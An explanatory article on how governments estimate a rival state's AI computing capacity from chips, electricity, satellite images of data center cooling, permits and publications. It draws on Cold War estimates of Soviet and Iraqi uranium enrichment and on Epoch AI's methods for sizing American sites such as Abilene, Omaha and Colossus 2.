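# How states can track a rival's AI program from data centers, electricity, chips, people and publications

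## What can be observed of a rival's AI program

Tracking a rival's AI program means estimating from outside, without the rival's consent, how much computing power it has for AI, how it uses that power, and how good its AI models are. States tracked weapons programs in a similar way in the twentieth century, by estimating what a secret project could produce from what it consumed, such as electricity. This method suits AI because the largest models need tens of thousands of specialized chips, as well as factories to make the chips, buildings to house them and power stations to run them. An indicator is anything observable, such as a cooling tower or a shipment of chips, from which an analyst estimates a hidden quantity. Analysts most often want to estimate compute, meaning computing capacity usable for AI.

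A state can draw on its own satellites and sensors (its "national technical means"), intercepted communications, human sources, and customs and bank records from its own territory. Private analysts rely on open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or commercially available material such as news, permits and satellite images. Much of the published work comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose data center database covered 99 large sites in mid-2026. Intelligence agencies can add secret sources to this material, so public estimates are closer to the minimum a well-equipped state could know than to the maximum.

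### Why governments want to know

The clearest official record is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which President Joe Biden counted "avoiding strategic surprise" among the benefits of leading in AI. But the intelligence tasks in the public text were mostly defensive. Biden asked officials to get better at spotting foreign threats to American AI companies and their chip suppliers, and left the question of how to counter adversaries' own AI to a classified annex.

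The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is more direct. It recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security, where "frontier" means close to the best in the world. It assigns this work jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. The plan also recommends that intelligence officials help find out where exported chips are diverted and that CAISI assess what adversaries' models can do.

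Those were recommendations, but in June 2026 President Donald Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with an order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under it, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the whole "AI technology stack", from chips and servers through cloud services and data to models and their applications. The State Department must work out how to share the findings with allies. The order also has a classified annex, so the public text may not include all of the agencies' instructions.

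The most important rival here is China, which US intelligence agencies called "the most capable competitor" in AI in their March 2026 threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Researchers at IAPS, an American AI policy institute, welcomed the Action Plan's recommendation partly because many policymakers seemed unprepared for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although some public sources had pointed to its importance well beforehand.

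A more routine use of such observation is in export licensing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains a bill under which the Director of National Intelligence would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the government licenses an export of advanced AI technology. Each assessment would cover the recipient's dealings with China and the specific ways intelligence agencies could check compliance. It is harder to say whether a state could also base deterrence on such observation.

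### The chain from factory to model

AI chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Machines print circuit patterns on each wafer with light (lithography), etch it and coat it, repeating the cycle many times. According to the White House's Action Plan, the United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many of the components and processes involved. Their governments can therefore track a rival's chipmaking unusually well, because license applications, customs declarations and the toolmakers' sales records show which machines the rival has bought and roughly when. They see much less if the rival builds its own machines or buys through front companies.

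The factory then cuts the wafer into dies. A die is one piece of processed silicon, and an AI chip usually joins several. The joining step is advanced packaging. In most advanced AI chips it also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor dies, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processors busy. Some dies come out defective, and some finished chips fail; the share that works is the yield. An analyst who knows or guesses these quantities can estimate output:

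chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and a chip needs two dies. At a die yield of 30 percent there are enough good dies for 9,000 chips, and at 60 percent for 18,000. If the rival has memory for only 8,000 chips, it can finish no more than 8,000 at either yield. A satellite can show the factory and its extensions, but not its yield. That information has to come from employees, suppliers or intercepted messages, or from comparison with similar factories. Companies listed on a stock exchange disclose more. Epoch AI uses the reported revenue of the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD to work out how many chips of each type they sold.

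Finished chips are small, expensive and easy to move, so trade and financial records are more useful for tracking them than satellite images. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five methods that a state can use without the other side's approval: customs data, financial intelligence, remote sensing, whistleblowers and energy monitoring. A surge of chip imports into a region, far beyond what its known data centers need, would be a warning sign. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and the search may fail. But their scheme relies on inspections or on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. A state acting alone has neither, so tracking chips has less of an advantage over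 searching for buildings.

Satellites can detect large installations of AI chips by their cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a server rack of a current Nvidia type holds 72 processors in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid carries it out of the racks, and large chillers or cooling towers visible from above release it outdoors. Satellites can also see construction at sites such as OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, which covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. In the United States, permits and company announcements provide details that images lack.

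Private analysts can now study this link using commercial satellite images, and governments buy the same images. In the US, the National Reconnaissance Office buys most of this imagery and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sets the requirements. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in August 2026 that funding for commercial imagery was low and that the two agencies' efforts were not well coordinated.

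Analysts usually estimate a data center's compute from its electricity. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Epoch AI includes servers, network equipment and storage, but not cooling or other overheads. Dividing a site's total power capacity by its IT power capacity gives its peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). The 99 sites in the mid-2026 database had 20.4 gigawatts of total capacity and 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. Epoch AI notes that average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because machines stand idle or undergo maintenance. Transmission lines, substations and on-site power plants are visible from above, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. If the rival does not publish records of what a site draws from the grid, Wasil and colleagues expect that a state would need espionage to get them.

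To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100e as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. The conversion from power to H100e depends heavily on the generation of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in late 2028. That is 4.5 times the compute on two-thirds more power. An observer who measured the electricity perfectly but assumed the wrong chips would therefore still misjudge the site's computing power by a wide margin. H100e also counts only arithmetic speed. Memory and communication between chips also limit how well hardware serves users, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that accounts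 for them.

Chips in a data center do two main kinds of work. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model, often on thousands of chips at once. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely difficult to distinguish workloads by power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. Distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, makes training even harder to detect because no single site has to be large. To learn what the chips are doing, a rival state therefore has to rely on insiders, intercepted communications and intrusion into the developer's computers.

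Anyone can test the models at the end of the chain if their developer has released them. Observers can learn about unreleased models only from people and publications, including research papers, job advertisements, researchers who change employers, and leaks. These sources also provide evidence about every earlier link in the chain, and they are often the only evidence of how a developer trains its models.

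### Capacity, use and capability

Much confusion about a rival's progress comes from failing to distinguish capacity, use and capability. Capacity is how many chips the rival has and how fast they could run, use is what the rival runs on them, and capability is how good the resulting models are. Satellite images and trade records mostly measure capacity.

A data center's capacity can be a poor guide to its use. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, and that the whole training of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At its theoretical peak, the site could repeat that training in about 250,000 seconds, or three days. At the speeds that real training reaches, it would take perhaps a week or two. The site could also spend that time answering users' questions, or sit idle waiting for parts.

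Knowing who owns AI chips also doesn't establish who uses them, because developers rent much of their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates estimates of what developers use from estimates of what they own. The Omaha site is in the open, in a country with public permits, and Epoch AI has detailed figures for its chips and power, but it still marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

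Capability is even harder to observe. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, and an outside observer cannot count algorithms. A developer can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, to gain ability without the compute that the stronger model required. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House told agencies to help American companies resist "malicious distillation attacks". A count of chips is therefore weak evidence of how good a rival's best model is, although capacity still limits what the rival can train and how many users or military units it can serve.

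### How to judge an estimate

Wasil and colleagues say that a method for detecting violations of an AI agreement should give early and reliable warning signs. An observer needs the same even without an agreement. How well a method meets this standard depends on what share of the real sites it finds, by what factor its estimates may be off, how late its results come, and whether the observed party can falsify them.

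It is hard to measure what share of AI data centers observers have found, because they don't know how many they have missed. They can estimate it by comparing the compute at known sites with the number of chips the industry has produced. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this for a public dataset of more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that it covered 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. The missing systems may not have been concealed. Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that some data centers appear in no news report, rumor or database, even though no one had particularly tried to hide them. Data centers whose owners do try to conceal their existence or purpose should be harder to find. Errors in the production figures also affect the comparison. These figures are estimates, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives as ranges, with 90 percent confidence where possible, because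 companies do not consistently disclose what they sell.

Errors in this field are so large that factors describe them better than percentages. If an estimate of 100 megawatts may be off by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 200, which is roughly the worst case that TechSpot reported for estimates from cooling equipment. Errors also multiply when one estimate is built on another. If power and compute per megawatt are each uncertain by a factor of two, the resulting estimate of compute could be wrong by a factor of four. When the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is nearer a factor of 2.7. This is a reason to prefer short chains of inference, even when each step of a longer one looks sound.

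Estimates also go out of date quickly, because the quantities grow so fast. The leading AI data center had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in mid-2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the leader in 2026 has 1.4 million. That is nearly a fourfold increase per year, so an estimate of the largest site that was correct a year ago is now too low by almost a factor of four. States normally get some warning from construction, about two years at Abilene, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

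Every method has a known countermeasure. According to Wasil and colleagues, a rival could evade remote sensing by building underground halls or pumping heat into a large body of water, energy monitoring by placing a data center inside a power plant, financial intelligence by using shell companies, customs analysis by using domestic or older chips, and whistleblowers by relying on secrecy and small teams. Leaving a result out of a research paper takes almost no effort, whereas burying a gigawatt of cooling is a major engineering project that may itself attract attention. A rival may also want to look stronger than it is, and could build an empty hall with chillers beside it. The best protection is to compare indicators that the rival would have to falsify separately. If factories and imports have supplied far more chips than the known data centers could hold, the difference puts an upper limit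 on what might be hidden, though it also includes chips in storage, broken chips and chips at sites that nobody has looked for.

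## Earlier secret programs judged by their electricity: the Soviet Union and Iraq

During the Cold War, American analysts estimated the output of Soviet nuclear plants from the electricity supplied to them, and those estimates can now be checked against later evidence. Intelligence agencies did not recognize that an Iraqi site with a very large power supply was a nuclear site until after the 1991 Gulf War.

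Both countries were enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope uranium-235, and material for weapons typically contains about 90 percent. The Soviet Union first used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors pump a uranium gas through porous membranes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly more easily, so each membrane enriches the gas a little. A plant therefore needs many membranes, and its compressors run day and night. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent took about 600,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

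### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article for the CIA's journal, Henry Lowenhaupt describes how he and a colleague, Charles Reeves, used this link. In August 1958 Reeves showed him a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the office in Sverdlovsk that controlled the Urals power grid. A board on the wall had a diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Reeves had once run Boston's grid from a similar room. Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters on the board, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

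Reeves wanted to know how much power reached three places: a plutonium plant at Kyshtym, a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and a closed complex of unknown purpose near Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet Union kept the region's electricity supply secret, and the CIA had only two serious studies of the whole network, both German military reports from 1944. CIA economists were taking a different approach, estimating how much power the region generated and subtracting ordinary consumption. Their managers doubted that either method would work.

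Reeves first identified one long rectangle on the board as the Kama hydroelectric station, because its line connections matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation south of Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. He could name several more rectangles by following these lines across the board. He then tested his guess that certain dots stood for generators. A British delegation had reported in 1957 that the South Urals station had eight generators and the Mid-Urals station had five, and the dots on the board matched those numbers.

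The cropping had removed some of the lines Reeves most needed. Soviet publications described a 220-kilovolt line running 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk", but Reeves found that 102 miles along the railway led to Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant. A photograph from an American reconnaissance balloon, recovered in Iceland, then showed that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves and Lowenhaupt concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two nuclear sites in the north.

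Reeves still had to use the map to estimate the power flow in megawatts. Some dots on the substations could have meant either transformers or switches. If they were transformers, he could estimate the flow from them directly. He decided they were switches, so he calculated it from the generating stations and the lines connecting them. The work took about five months. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs.

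In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. That was about half of what the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge used. He put Kyshtym's reactor at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, and the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 megawatts. A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura that July. Analysts concluded from the pictures that Reeves's figure for Verkh-Neyvinsk was about 10 percent too high and that he had been right about the switches. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so they could not check that estimate.

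This is impressive, though the U-2 check was itself an estimate from photographs. Lowenhaupt also chose a success to write about, and he remarks that intelligence analysts rarely get such confirmation. The U-2 pictures, not the power estimate, showed that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was a site for making and storing nuclear weapons. According to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011), the complex had earlier housed an electromagnetic enrichment plant, the type that analysts later missed in Iraq.

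### From megawatts to uranium

Lowenhaupt calls a plant's output "directly proportional" to the power it consumes, but he doesn't give the ratio. If the Soviet plant had been as efficient as Oak Ridge, half the power would have produced half the uranium, but American analysts did not know whether it was. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* cites a 1965 intelligence estimate in which the agencies had reasonably accurate figures for the diffusion plants' power consumption but were very unsure of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of their output.

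The power estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk, corrected for the U-2 evidence, was about 900 megawatts. At 600,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, that would produce about 13 tons of weapons-grade uranium a year. But Podvig, working from later Russian sources, puts the plant's capacity at the end of 1957 at 0.9 million separative work units (a standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, which by his conversion is a little over 4 tons. The power estimate was nearly right, but the output estimate would have been three times too high. Some of the gap may come from comparing different dates, because upgrades between 1958 and 1962 doubled the plant's capacity, though even the doubled capacity would have made only 8 or 9 tons a year. Podvig's reconstruction could also be too low, or some of the power may have gone to other uses.

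Analysts needed separate evidence to tell which process a plant used. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how the CIA worked out what the Soviet Union was doing near Tomsk, in Siberia. In 1956 a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from an ethnic German who had lived there. Laboratories found uranium on it at 50 parts per billion, slightly enriched in uranium-235. They found no uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so the uranium had not come from a reactor or from fallout. Lowenhaupt concluded that Tomsk had an enrichment plant. A German tailor who had worked nearby gave the location, and a U-2 photographed the site in August 1957.

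Interpreters needed months and outside consultants to understand such photographs, because Soviet engineers had designed their plants from scratch and the layouts were unfamiliar. Lowenhaupt had expected the photographs to settle most questions, but they couldn't show how long each part of the site had been running, which analysts needed to know to estimate the total uranium produced. A defector who had served in a construction brigade there answered many of those questions in 1958.

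Soviet planners considered such visible signs from the start. Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, argued for building the first plutonium complex beside a lake, because the lake could cool the plant without cooling towers, whose steam would give it away. But the Soviets could not hide an industry this large from above in the long run, and by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center producing uranium or plutonium for weapons.

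American intelligence had not noticed that one of the Soviet diffusion plants was changing its process. A centrifuge separates uranium gas by spinning it at high speed, and uses far less electricity than diffusion. According to a declassified American study, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a small centrifuge plant for weapons uranium would need only about 3 megawatts and would be difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country. The Soviet Union had started a pilot centrifuge plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1957. It was too small to affect Reeves's estimate, since it had less than 0.2 percent of the site's capacity by Podvig's figures. But in 1964 American intelligence still judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. According to Bukharin, a full industrial centrifuge plant was already running at the site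 that year, while Podvig dates its completion to 1966. By 1971 centrifuges provided almost four-fifths of the site's capacity, so electricity was no longer a good guide to its output.

Outsiders went on underestimating Soviet uranium production for decades. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister put the country's stock of highly enriched uranium at more than twice the commonly believed figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. It's unclear how much of that error came from overlooking centrifuges, but overlooking them would have led to a large underestimate, since Podvig estimates that they did about 70 percent of all Soviet enrichment work up to 1988.

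### Tarmiya

Iraq chose electromagnetic separation. This method uses machines called calutrons, which fire a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter ions more sharply, so separate collectors can catch the two isotopes. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for its first atomic bombs and found them slow and inefficient.

Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe the main plant from their experience as inspectors. It stood at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. The largest building measured about 80 by 120 meters. Two transformer buildings, one on each side of it, held a total of 132 one-megawatt transformers, and a substation on the site could supply 175 megawatts. Iraq was building a copy of the whole complex at Ash Sharqat, in the north.

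During the war, intelligence agencies thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment from it. That reaction convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed both complexes in large air raids, though they still did not know what the building was for.

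Analysts made this mistake mainly because almost nobody was looking for calutrons. American analysts had ruled them out because they performed poorly in the 1940s, and most experts expected centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. But Iraq had cheap electricity and hydroelectric plants that often stood idle, and an Iraqi evaluation finished in 1981 had found electromagnetic separation, the method calutrons use, to be the most appropriate technology for Iraq, the Arms Control Association reports. Iraqi engineers also improved on the American design with modern electronic controls. Davis and Kay think that failing to allow for such improvements contributed substantially to the misjudgment.

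The electricity supply should have raised doubts about the centrifuge theory. Tarmiya's substation could deliver nearly 60 times the 3 megawatts that the American study gave for a small centrifuge plant. But much of the supply was hard to see from above, because the line into the site ran underground and the transformers stood behind doors. Tarmiya also lacked air defenses and multiple outer fences, which probably made it look less sensitive than it was. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

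Trade records were little help. Export controls did not cover calutron materials and components. Iraq ordered the largest iron parts from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have alerted intelligence agencies anyway.

The first United Nations inspectors arrived in May 1991, under the terms of the ceasefire. At Tarmiya, the power supply and the layout of the main building pointed to electromagnetic separation, and the inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles. Some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on an outdated method. During the inspectors' visit, a defector left Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project.

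By then observers had also seen Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large round objects that might be parts of magnets. Inspectors tried to examine equipment at a military site on June 23, but Iraqi officials kept them out for three days, and the site was empty when they got in. On June 28 they arrived unannounced at another compound, at Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Inspectors drove around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men shot at them. The photographs proved that Iraq had a major undeclared program, and Iraq then admitted to its enrichment work under pressure from the United Nations.

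Analysts who had recognized the process would still have had trouble estimating its output. Engineers had designed the main building for 70 separators, which could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the bombing began, only 8 were operating. One of them ran at about two-thirds of its designed beam current and was available 15 to 25 percent of the time, compared with a planned 55 percent. If all 8 had performed like that one, the plant would have run at about 3 percent of its designed output. Iraq told inspectors that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, far below weapons grade.

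### What a megawatt is worth

The two cases show that a power figure is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know the process and its yield. A diffusion plant using the full 175 megawatts available at Tarmiya all year could have made between 0.8 and 2.5 tons of weapons-grade uranium, depending on which of the two efficiencies for Verkh-Neyvinsk is right. Tarmiya's design output was at least 25 times smaller, so an analyst who assumed diffusion would have overestimated it. If a plant uses centrifuges, an analyst who assumes diffusion will greatly underestimate its output.

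The ratio of output to electricity is less stable for AI than for a diffusion plant whose equipment stays the same. Based on Epoch AI's figures, new chips should raise the compute per megawatt at Google's Omaha site about 2.7-fold by late 2028, and algorithmic efficiency also changes.

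## American data centers measured from images and permits

American AI data centers are the best place to check how well an outsider can measure compute, because utilities, local governments and the companies themselves publish figures to compare with the estimates. A state watching a rival would have equally good images but far fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public description of how to make these estimates. The researchers find a site, estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside, and then estimate how many chips that power could run.

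### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually learns that a site exists from company announcements, news, social media and commercial databases, rather than from images. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. Researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

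Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row along the building. In the United States, the substation is usually an open gray slab with transformers and cables. In China, a building often covers the substation, so an analyst trained on American sites has to look for the cables instead.

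Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels 30 centimeters wide or smaller.

Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists at least the number and capacity of the generators. Many applications also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often buy enough generators to carry a site's full load, so generator capacity is a guide to peak power, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, and by May 2026 it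 was regrading the land for a different design with nine buildings.

### From fans to megawatts

To turn visible cooling equipment into a power figure, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between their capacity and what a satellite can see, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. The resulting model gives the capacity of one unit. Two formulas do the rest:

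IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, so cooling capacity is somewhat higher than IT power but lower than total power. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

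One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, and one such ton removes 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts:

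144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which confirms the estimate of the towers' cooling capacity but not of the building's computing power. Since the cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, the formula converts 210.5 megawatts of cooling to at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts for each of the site's three operating buildings, so an analyst who had only the image would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's summary of the site does not explain the gap. Some towers may be spares, or the towers may also cool ordinary servers that Epoch AI does not count as AI compute.

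### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to a number of chips, Epoch AI uses a third formula:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Power per chip is the rated power of the AI chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for storage and the rest of the network. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.74 to cover both overheads.

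xAI's second large site in Memphis, Tennessee, provides real numbers for this. SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, disclosed in a securities filing that the first group of chips there had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes that phrase to mean the power of the servers. Each processor then accounts for 1.9 kilowatts of server power, or 2.2 kilowatts with the IT overhead, and the whole group for 239 megawatts of IT power. Each also counts as about 2.5 H100e, which makes 278,000 H100e in all.

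Analysts rarely have such a disclosure. Without one, Epoch AI assumes that a building contains the chips its owner was buying one quarter before it opened. Images sometimes help identify the chip. The later buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers with a chip that uses more power, so Epoch AI chose Nvidia's B300. Mistakes about the owner carry over into the compute estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the chip owner at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and so assumed an older mix of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, this cut the site's projected compute from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

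### Six figures for one building in Abilene

Abilene is the best-documented site. Epoch AI found six sources for the total power of one of the site's eight buildings, some direct reports and others based on the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, so the highest was 37 percent above the lowest. Epoch AI judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy.

Later disclosures support a figure near the bottom of the range. On September 10, 2026, an executive of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been handed over to the customer. That is 103 megawatts per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that Crusoe, which built the site, had earlier reported the same IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, each building would draw 144 megawatts in total. Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project, so their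 figures are hardly independent, but the chip count provides a separate check. Crusoe disclosed about 50,000 Nvidia processors per building. At the 2.2 kilowatts per processor implied by the SpaceX filing, they would need 109 megawatts, only 6 percent more than Crusoe's figure.

Companies often don't say whether they mean IT power or total power, and at Abilene total power is 40 percent higher. An analyst who mistook Oracle's 618 megawatts for total power would have estimated IT power at about 440 megawatts.

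Epoch AI has had more trouble telling when buildings start operating than estimating their power. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, described four of the Abilene buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operating, which meant two buildings, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. In overhead images, buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete since March, though fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. The current total of 824 megawatts is also partly a guess, because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI assumed they would need the same seven months as an earlier building that had looked equally finished.

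The dates that Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 were also a little too early. It expected Fairwater's first phase to open in March 2026, and Microsoft announced the opening in April. It expected Abilene to pass one gigawatt of total power in July, but Epoch's later figures put this in about November. Colossus 2 seems to have been two to four months behind forecast. An error of a few months is small for projects that take about two years, and a state worried about surprise is safer expecting a data center too early than too late.

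### How far off the power estimates are

A cooling unit's capacity depends on how its operator runs it, including the fan speed, which photographs cannot show. This causes the factor-of-two uncertainty that TechSpot reported, but in practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI also calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

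This record probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model is usually less accurate on cases it was not tuned on, especially in a country whose companies buy different cooling equipment.

Estimates of Colossus 2's power from images can be compared with the securities filing. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts. The figure in the filing was 210 megawatts for the servers, or 239 with the IT overhead, so the cooling estimate was 5 to 16 percent low. The cooling equipment visible in June 2026 suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power, compared with 946 derived from the filing. Both estimates are within the published error range.

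These estimates are accurate enough to refute a large exaggeration. When Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's latest image showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the true cooling capacity had been twice the estimate, it would have been well short of one gigawatt.

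The worst published error came at Fairwater, where Epoch AI mistook rows of large fans for cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which the researchers recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. A cooling tower evaporates water, which removes much more heat than dry air does, so a fan of similar size that only moves air provides far less cooling. PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin* reports that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 meters) across, on a closed water loop. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power. If all the fans serve that building, each supports about 2 megawatts of computing, whereas the slightly smaller fans in Omaha each have a cooling capacity of 15 megawatts.

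The mistaken figure was three to four times too high, which was absurd enough to expose the error. A misidentification that inflated a building's power by only half might have gone unnoticed. Even after the error was found, Fairwater's power remained difficult to estimate. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still estimated each building's total power at around a gigawatt, but warned that these estimates were more speculative than its others. Based on the current figure for IT power, the first building's total is probably below 520 megawatts.

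An analyst can also misjudge from an image what a building is for. Epoch AI counted five ordinary Meta data centers and a large tent in New Albany as part of Meta's AI capacity until an industry expert familiar with the project said they were not. The correction reduced the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. An intelligence agency would need a human source inside the rival's industry to make the same correction.

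### Buildings without visible fans

The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard data center. The building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, but it has no obvious fans outside and its cooling system is hard to analyze from above. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. Until then, a large company can run many AI chips without the most useful visible sign of them. Amazon had no need to hide its chips, but a rival that wanted to hide its own could copy the design if it accepted less computing in each building.

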